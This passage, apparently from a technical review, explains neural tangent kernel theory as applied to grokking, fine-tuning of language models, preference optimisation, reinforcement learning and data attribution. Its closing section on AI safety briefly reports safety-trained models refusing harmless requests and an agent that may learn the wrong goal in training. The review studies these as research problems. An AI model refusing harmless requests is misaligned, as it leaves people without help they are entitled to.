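- The training set is large enough for a feature-learning network to generalise, but not so large that test loss simply follows training loss.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

Their simplest example is a two-layer network that learns the target (β·x)²/2 from inputs in D dimensions. For one version of the network, the initial kernel needs about D²/2 examples, while a feature-learning network needs a number proportional to D. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, grokking is therefore possible with roughly 100 to 5,000 examples.

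The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change how lazy the network is. When Kumar and colleagues multiplied the output by a larger factor, which makes training lazier, test loss fell later. With a very large factor, the network's final performance was poor, as it is for regression with the initial kernel. With a small factor, the delay disappeared. Changing this factor also gradually removed grokking from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, notes that larger targets or smaller initial weights also shorten the delay, because they move training out of the lazy regime.

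Mohamadi and colleagues directly measured the empirical tangent kernel of two-layer networks trained on modular addition. The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then it changed drastically. Shrinking the initial weights closed the gap between the training and test curves, although in one version of the task both curves then rose more slowly.

### Weight decay and the length of the delay

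Something must move a network that already fits its training data towards a different solution, and in many experiments weight decay does this. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. Early training leads to a solution that overfits, and a later bias towards small weights corrects it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the second phase as a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data.

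The earlier linear model, in which four training examples share one predictive feature and each also has a private one, shows both phases. Let the weight on each feature be u² − v², where u and v both start at 100. Early training is lazy and gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 and each private feature 0.2. Weight decay then penalises u² + v², whose smallest possible value for a weight w is |w|. The absolute values of the fitted weights sum to 1.6, but a weight of 1 on the shared feature alone fits the data equally well. The network therefore drifts towards that solution, which is also correct on new examples.

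The length of the delay depends on how quickly the product uv shrinks. Training stays lazy while uv is much larger than the fitted weights, and uv decays as exp(−2λt) regardless of the data. With a weight decay of λ = 0.001, uv takes about 4,600 units of time to fall from 10,000 to 1, while fitting the labels takes less than 0.001 units. Doubling λ would halve the delay.

Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay, on both the polynomial task and modular arithmetic, while the weight norm increased. This rules out a decrease in weight norm as the general cause. In their view, large initial weights encourage grokking because they make training lazy. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal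 role of weight norm as unclear.

### Do gradient measures give advance warning?

With weight decay, the loss gradient on the plateau is small but not zero, because training must keep correcting the shrinkage of the outputs. Suppose that multiplying every parameter by s multiplies the output by s^h, as in many networks without biases. Weight decay then shrinks the outputs at the rate λhy once they match the labels y. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the residuals settle where the two effects balance, so that Kr/n = −λhy. The norm of the training-loss gradient, without the weight decay term, is then

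‖∇L‖ = λh √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

The same quantity appears in Arora and colleagues' bound, but here it depends on a kernel that changes. The table tracks the four-example model, for which h = 2. The cosine is between the loss gradients of two training examples, and the last column is normalised kernel-target alignment.

| Time | Squared error on a new example | ‖∇L‖/λ | Cosine | Kernel-target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
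| 1 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.040 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.034 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 6,000 | 0.008 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 7,000 | 0.0006 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The gradient norm rises more than twentyfold before test error changes, because weight decay is shrinking the kernel. It would also rise if the labels alternated between +1 and −1 and the shared feature predicted nothing, so the rise is a sign that the lazy phase is ending, but not that the network will generalise. The cosine and the kernel-target alignment give more information about the solution, but they change at about the same time as test error.

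Transformers trained with cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser do not follow this formula, so its predictions about gradient norms and cosines may not hold for them. Direct measurements of the kernel in grokking networks are more relevant. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a two-layer network on modular addition with p = 29. The network began to generalise around epoch 75 and finished around epoch 100. A group of the kernel's leading eigenvectors gradually aligned with the functions of a + b, and the alignment rose fastest near the start of the transition. Since the correct answer is a function of a + b, this is a form of kernel-target alignment. The smooth rise before the jump in accuracy could serve as a warning, but only for someone who already knows which functions to look for. An observer also can't identify the moment of fastest growth until it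 has passed.

The rank of the weight matrices is not an early sign of generalisation either. Chopra found that it fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 per cent. Limiting the rank from the start did not make generalisation happen sooner. Limiting the rank of one of the transformer's weight matrices delayed it, and limiting the rank of the embedding, which turns each number into a vector, prevented it in 15 of 20 runs.

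### Other accounts of grokking

Some researchers explain grokking by asking which of the solutions that fit the data is most probable. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings define the same function. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε falls. For the loss a² + b², the volume is proportional to ε, so the coefficient is 1. For the loss a², which does not depend on b, the volume is proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is 1/2.

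If two regions have equal training loss and the number of training examples, n, is large, the region whose coefficient is lower by 1 is about n times as probable. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising region to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. For two-layer quadratic networks that learn addition modulo p, they derive a formula in which each active hidden unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, so solutions that need fewer units are favoured. Rescaling the network's weights can change its sharpness but not the coefficient.

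This account complements the lazy-to-rich explanation because it concerns which solution is preferred, while the timing still depends on the optimiser. Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient from training data during actual training runs, and it tracked the onset of generalisation. The coefficient might therefore be used to detect grokking without test labels, although tracking the onset is easier than predicting it.

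Rubin and colleagues also use a Bayesian model in which a student network learns from a teacher. Mainali (2026) explains in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* that some of the student's hidden units abruptly align with the teacher's direction at a critical point, as in a phase transition. This supports the view that feature learning matters. However, the model describes which weights are probable at equilibrium, so it cannot by itself explain how many training steps the change takes.

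Delayed generalisation can occur without feature learning. Cullen and colleagues cite work that found it in linear regression, where the tangent kernel never changes. This can happen, for instance, when a linear model starts with large random weights. Training quickly corrects the weights along the directions present in the training inputs, but only weight decay removes the components along other directions, so errors on new inputs fall much later. A delay alone is therefore not evidence of a lazy-to-rich transition, and researchers need to check whether the kernel has changed.

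### Using the tangent kernel to find features

Lin mainly aimed to identify what a trained network has learned. An eigenvector of the empirical tangent kernel assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so it can detect some property of the inputs. For each output of the two-layer network, the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The first group's eigenvectors matched the Fourier features of a and of b separately, and the second group's matched those of a + b and a − b. The second group scored 26.5 out of a possible 28 for its match with the features of a + b, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

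The network uses all 14 frequencies, and together their sines and cosines can represent any function of a + b whose average is zero. This match therefore shows that the kernel picks out functions of a + b, but not that it favours Fourier features over other ways of writing them. The first group is less surprising, because it was already present at initialisation. It arises because the first-layer part of the kernel is zero for two pairs that do not share a number in the same position.

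A one-layer transformer provided stronger evidence, because its kernel distinguished the features the network used from those it did not. In the run that Lin analysed, the network used only two of the 14 frequencies, and which ones a network uses depends on its random starting point. The leading eigenvectors of the output layer's kernel matched the features of a + b at those two frequencies, with a score of 3.97 out of 4.

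Lin then tested Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, on 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. The target features were grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. In each of the model's 18 layers, Lin took 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for one weight matrix and 25 principal components of the activations. For each property, Lin used half the passages to choose the best eigenvector and the best principal component, then scored both on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

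The kernel's eigenvectors did better than the principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, but their average lead was only 0.03. They scored 0.99 against 0.96 for nouns, and 0.80 against 0.72 for plurals. The principal components did better only at detecting the third person. Some agreement between the eigenvectors and the properties is expected, because the properties describe the model's own prediction and the kernel consists of gradients of the model's outputs. This agreement does not show that the eigenvectors reveal the intermediate steps of the model's computation. Lin also cautions that the model and dataset were small and that the evidence is correlational, since no experiment changed the model's behaviour by acting on an eigenvector.

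In *Progress Report* (November 2026), Lin announced that the programme to find features in this way was no longer a priority. The researchers had hoped to learn whether two observations from modular addition apply more widely: a gap opens in the kernel's spectrum once the network has learned the features, and the eigenvectors rotate towards those features during learning. They used mean-field theory, which describes a network by the distribution of its hidden units.

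Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for such a method, because its symmetry sorts the kernel's eigenvectors into clean groups and researchers know the correct features in advance. A language model has no comparable symmetry, and researchers have no complete list of features to check against, so a moderate match with a few grammatical categories leaves most of the eigenvectors unexplained.

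## Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Fine-tuning takes a network pretrained on a large general dataset and continues training it on a smaller, more specific one. The lazy regime is more likely to describe this stage than pretraining, because fine-tuning starts with useful features and often moves the parameters only slightly, whereas a randomly initialised language model has to learn almost all its features.

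The relevant kernel is now the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights θ_pre, not at random initialisation:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_pre)·∇f(x′; θ_pre).

If fine-tuning is lazy, it amounts to kernel regression with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, starting from the pretrained model's outputs. Pretraining has shaped this kernel, so it can capture similarities between inputs that a random network's kernel would miss. The kernel does not depend on the fine-tuning labels as long as the pretraining data did not include them, so theorems that require a kernel chosen without the training labels can apply.

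The ratio κ is proportional to the size of the residuals, and a small κ indicates that training will be lazy. A model that already nearly solves the new task has small residuals, so its κ is small and it can fit the labels before its output gradients change much.

### When fine-tuning matches kernel regression

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters that predicts missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and drew five random training sets for each. They used prompts to turn each task into filling in a blank. For film reviews, they added "It was" and a blank after the review, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

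The table gives test accuracy in per cent for fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent and for regression with the pretrained kernel. In the last two tasks, the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
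| Film reviews (MR) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Question types (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |

Kernel regression consistently did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. Similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning was lazy, so Malladi and colleagues also tested the training itself. They required the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries to stay below 2. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests. The thresholds were chosen by hand and are lenient, because a typical kernel entry could nearly triple and still count as fixed.

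The prompt made a large difference. Without one, fine-tuning needs a new output layer, and the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it trailed by only 3 with a prompt. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem that assumes pretrained models' error on the prompted task, before any fine-tuning, shrinks to zero as the models become wider. Under this assumption, fine-tuning a sufficiently wide model leaves its output gradients almost unchanged. A new random output layer breaks the assumption because its initial error does not shrink to zero. The theorem describes a limit in which the model has almost nothing left to learn, much like the rescaled networks that Liu and colleagues objected to.

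Five tasks consistently failed the tests for lazy training, which the researchers attribute to their prompts. The prompt for question types was only a colon, and the one for entailment produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI even though the pretrained model already did much better than chance on them. On two related tasks, the model started near chance and the kernel still matched fine-tuning. Good performance before fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably predict that the kernel will do well.

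On the news topic task, the kernel matched fine-tuning, but training with Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, was not lazy. This is why the separate tests matter. The researchers suggest that lazy training with a very small learning rate would have solved the task, but the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger.

### Adam and low-rank adapters

Adam rescales each parameter's update using the history of its gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, it behaves roughly like sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. For a step on one example x′, Malladi and colleagues show that the corresponding kernel is

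k_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)).

This kernel is not symmetric, and it can reverse a conclusion about gradient alignment. Suppose two examples have output gradients (3, −2, −2) and (10, 1, 1), and both outputs are too high. The inner product is 26, so a small gradient descent step on the second example lowers the loss on the first. A small sign step replaces the second gradient with its signs, (1, 1, 1), which changes the inner product to −1, so the step raises the loss on the first example.

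In the prompted tasks, Adam and stochastic gradient descent reached accuracies within four points of each other, so the difference between kernels mattered little. For later training, Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

Many practitioners fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a weight matrix W and add to it the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts with random entries and A starts at zero. If G is the gradient of the output with respect to W, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, a random projection of G. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so an adapter of sufficiently high rank has nearly the same tangent kernel as full fine-tuning. This helps to explain why adapters work, but only in cases where full fine-tuning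 is lazy. Adapters and full fine-tuning performed similarly on several prompted tasks.

The approximation can be rough when the adapter's rank is low. If G has rank one, the typical relative error in its squared length is √(2/q) for an adapter of rank q, which is 50 per cent for q = 8 and 12.5 per cent for q = 128. The kernel is a sum over layers, so errors in different layers partly cancel.

These results concern one model and small classification tasks. Later studies of larger text-generating models mostly apply the kernel one training step at a time, which does not require the kernel to stay constant.

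### How training on one answer changes the others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how one training step on an answer changes the probabilities of other answers. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the full derivation. For a model that predicts one token (a word or part of a word), a step on example x_u changes the log-probabilities on input x by approximately

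−η A(x) K(x, x_u) G(x_u).

G contains the predicted probabilities on x_u, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability, which is the residual for the cross-entropy loss. K is the empirical tangent kernel, now a matrix with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to 1. For longer answers, the effects of the individual tokens add up.

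To follow these effects over many steps, Ren assumes only that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable, so if x_u affects one input more than another now, it will still do so later. In a network trained on MNIST, the size of the kernel kept changing after the first 30 passes through the data, but the ranking between digits was fairly stable. Training on a 4, for example, affected predictions for 9s more than those for 0s. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland also checked this assumption for language models.

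They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, using 5,000 examples from each of two collections of human preferences. On 500 of the prompts, they tracked 14 kinds of response. When they trained on the preferred answers:

- The probability of the training answer rose throughout.
- Rephrased versions of it first rose and then fell.
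- Ungrammatical responses fell steadily.
- Correct answers to other training questions kept rising, even though they did not answer the question asked.

The first three trends follow from two effects. Training on an answer also makes similar answers more likely, and because probabilities must sum to 1, other answers tend to become less likely. As the model becomes confident in the training answer, G shrinks, which weakens the first effect. Ren hypothesises that the last trend could be one way fine-tuning encourages hallucination, since a model might reuse a phrase from one answer where it does not belong. The researchers judged similarity by meaning and wording instead of calculating the kernel between responses, so the experiments support the direction of the predictions but not their size.

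### Pushing down rejected answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Researchers had noticed that long training can make both answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability mainly to whichever output was most likely.

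Suppose four answers have probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 per cent, and a gradient step of size 1 is taken to make the last one less likely. The step lowers the last answer's score and raises each other answer's score in proportion to its own current probability. The new probabilities are about 89.0, 8.7, 2.1 and 0.2 per cent. The second and third answers lose almost half their probability, although the step did not target them.

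In a single step on the same context, an equal push up on a preferred answer would cancel this effect. But in a long response, the preferred and rejected texts soon diverge, so the pushes apply to different contexts and no longer cancel. In the experiments, the probability lost by other responses moved towards the most likely token at each position.

Ren tested a remedy based on this explanation. Before DPO, the model trains on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which makes the rejected ones more likely. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the modified model's responses to the ordinary model's in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 per cent. Before DPO, both figures were about 47 per cent. The improvement supports the explanation, although training on more text could also have contributed.

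*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained to prefer correct code, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also process images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to residuals that grow rapidly along directions of high curvature. This can happen under the squared loss because gradient ascent reverses the sign in the kernel equation, so a residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows as exp(λt/n), fastest where λ is large.

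### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. This often reduces the variety of the model's outputs. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) explains this loss of variety by splitting the tangent kernel into two parts. One part comes from training the output layer, and is the inner product of the final hidden features on two inputs. The other comes from training the layers below.

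If all feature inner products are non-negative, the first part causes a reward for a sampled token to raise that token's log-probability more than any other's, in every context. Since the model samples tokens from its own distribution, this tends to make already likely tokens more likely. The measured cosine similarities between features were all positive, averaging 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B (minimum 0.25) and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (minimum 0.04). In the experiments, the models' output distributions became more concentrated during training.

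The argument is incomplete because it concerns single samples. If every answer received the same reward, the updates would cancel on average over the model's own samples and would not consistently push it towards the most likely tokens. The loss of variety must therefore also depend on which answers receive higher rewards. Tomihari also found that the output layer changed fastest and that training it alone first sped up the rest of training.

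### How pretraining sets the fine-tuning regime

In some models, fine-tuning is not lazy. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) solve a model in which each input feature's weight is the difference of two products. Each product has one factor in the first layer and one in the output layer. After pretraining, they reset the output layer to a chosen scale and train the model on a new task until it fits every label.

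Let b be a feature's weight after pretraining and c the overall scale of the initial weights. The relative scale λ runs from −1, where the first layer starts at zero, to 1, where the output layer does. If the reset output weights are close to zero, the feature's coefficient in the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning is

a = 2(1 + λ)(c + √(c² + b²)).

Fine-tuning chooses the solution with the smallest total penalty. A new weight z costs about z²/(2a) if it is much smaller than a, which is the penalty for kernel regression with the pretrained kernel. If z is much larger than a, the cost grows roughly in proportion to |z|, which favours solutions with few features. The regime therefore depends on how large the new weights must be compared with a. With c = 0.01:

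| Relative scale λ | a, feature with b = 1 | a, feature with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02 | 0.04 |
| −0.9 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

In both rows, the kernel favours the pretrained feature by about fifty to one. If the new task needs weights near 1, a network with λ = −0.9 will also change its features substantially during fine-tuning, because 1 is well above 0.20. Anguita and colleagues find that this combination of reusing and refining features generalises best when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features. Very large initial weights, or a large reset output layer, give all features similar coefficients and erase the benefit of pretraining.

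The same settings affected generalisation in residual networks trained on images and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The exact formula depends on the squared loss, gradient flow and a reset output layer, but language models usually keep their output layer during fine-tuning.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour. A gradient step on example i changes the loss on a test example by about −η g_i·g_test, so summing these changes over all the steps taken on example i estimates its total effect. Ren describes the one-step analysis as a local version of influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to deep learning in 2017 to trace predictions back to training data.

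Even with a fixed kernel, an example's contribution to a prediction differs from the effect of removing that example and retraining. In the two-example model with labels (1, −1), the prediction on the unseen input with output gradient (0.6, 0.8) is −1.8, the sum of 3.0 from the first example and −4.8 from the second. Subtracting the second contribution leaves 3.0, but retraining without the second example gives a prediction of 0.6, because the first example's coefficient also changes.

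A changing kernel adds another difficulty. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) criticise current methods for treating influence as static. They predicted that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves between stages of learning. They confirmed this in a toy model and observed such changes in language models. A gradient product from the final checkpoint can therefore identify the examples that matter at that point without showing which ones produced the behaviour earlier.

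### What a small-network result needs to carry over

The table lists four conditions for using a gradient result from a small network to infer something about a large one, and the evidence for each.

| Condition | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same regime | Constant-kernel formulas fail if the features change | Eight of 14 tasks passed the tests of Malladi and colleagues; the ranking assumption of Ren and Sutherland is weaker |
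| Same optimiser | Adam changes the kernel | Good agreement on short prompted tasks; no general kernel for large-batch Adam |
| Comparable loss | The formulas for average test error assume the squared loss | One-step formulas extend to cross-entropy, DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Comparable data structure | Test error depends on how the target lies along the kernel's eigenfunctions | Results vary with the prompt and the task |

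The first condition concerns the network's regime, not its size. Under the maximal update parametrisation, a small model's learning rate carries over to a large one, but its tangent kernel and test error may not.

Data structure is the least tested condition. Malladi and colleagues compared the accuracy of kernel regression and fine-tuning, but did not predict either accuracy from the kernel's eigenvalues and the target. Lin studied eigenvectors in a small language model, but did not relate the kernel to test error either. In large models, there is currently better evidence for one-step predictions of which outputs will rise or fall than for predictions of test error.

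### Uses in AI safety

Some safety researchers hoped the tangent kernel would show which of several possible behaviours a network will learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a summary written for alignment researchers in 2022, gives the example of a game-playing agent that always finds a coin at the end of the level during training. The training data cannot show whether the agent is learning to reach the coin or the end of the level. In the lazy regime, the kernel determines which behaviour the network learns, because the network fits the data with the function of smallest kernel norm.

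The summary concludes that we can learn "not too much" about alignment from the theory so far, mainly because nobody knows how to express a concept such as deception in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions. Readers also objected that the theory cannot explain feature learning or transfer between tasks. Using the kernel at the pretrained weights partly answers the objection about transfer, but pretraining must still produce that kernel.

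Alignment researchers have also drawn the more modest lesson that they should check whether a safety method works in the lazy regime, where training only perturbs the weights and everything the network can learn is, in some sense, present from the start. A method that relies on a network building up structure slowly may fail this check. Passing it is not enough, however, because real training sets are often large relative to the network's width, and many gradient steps help even from a careful initialisation. A safety method would still have to work over long training paths.

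The one-step analysis already has a narrow practical use. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to safety-trained models that refuse harmless requests, to study how training on some prompts affects their responses to others. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only the first token of each response.

Simon and colleagues make a broader case for "learning mechanics", their name for a mathematical science of how networks train. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI systems, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the important variables could help with reliability and oversight, and could support efforts to interpret what happens inside networks. They present rigorous foundations for safety work as a goal of such a theory rather than a result.
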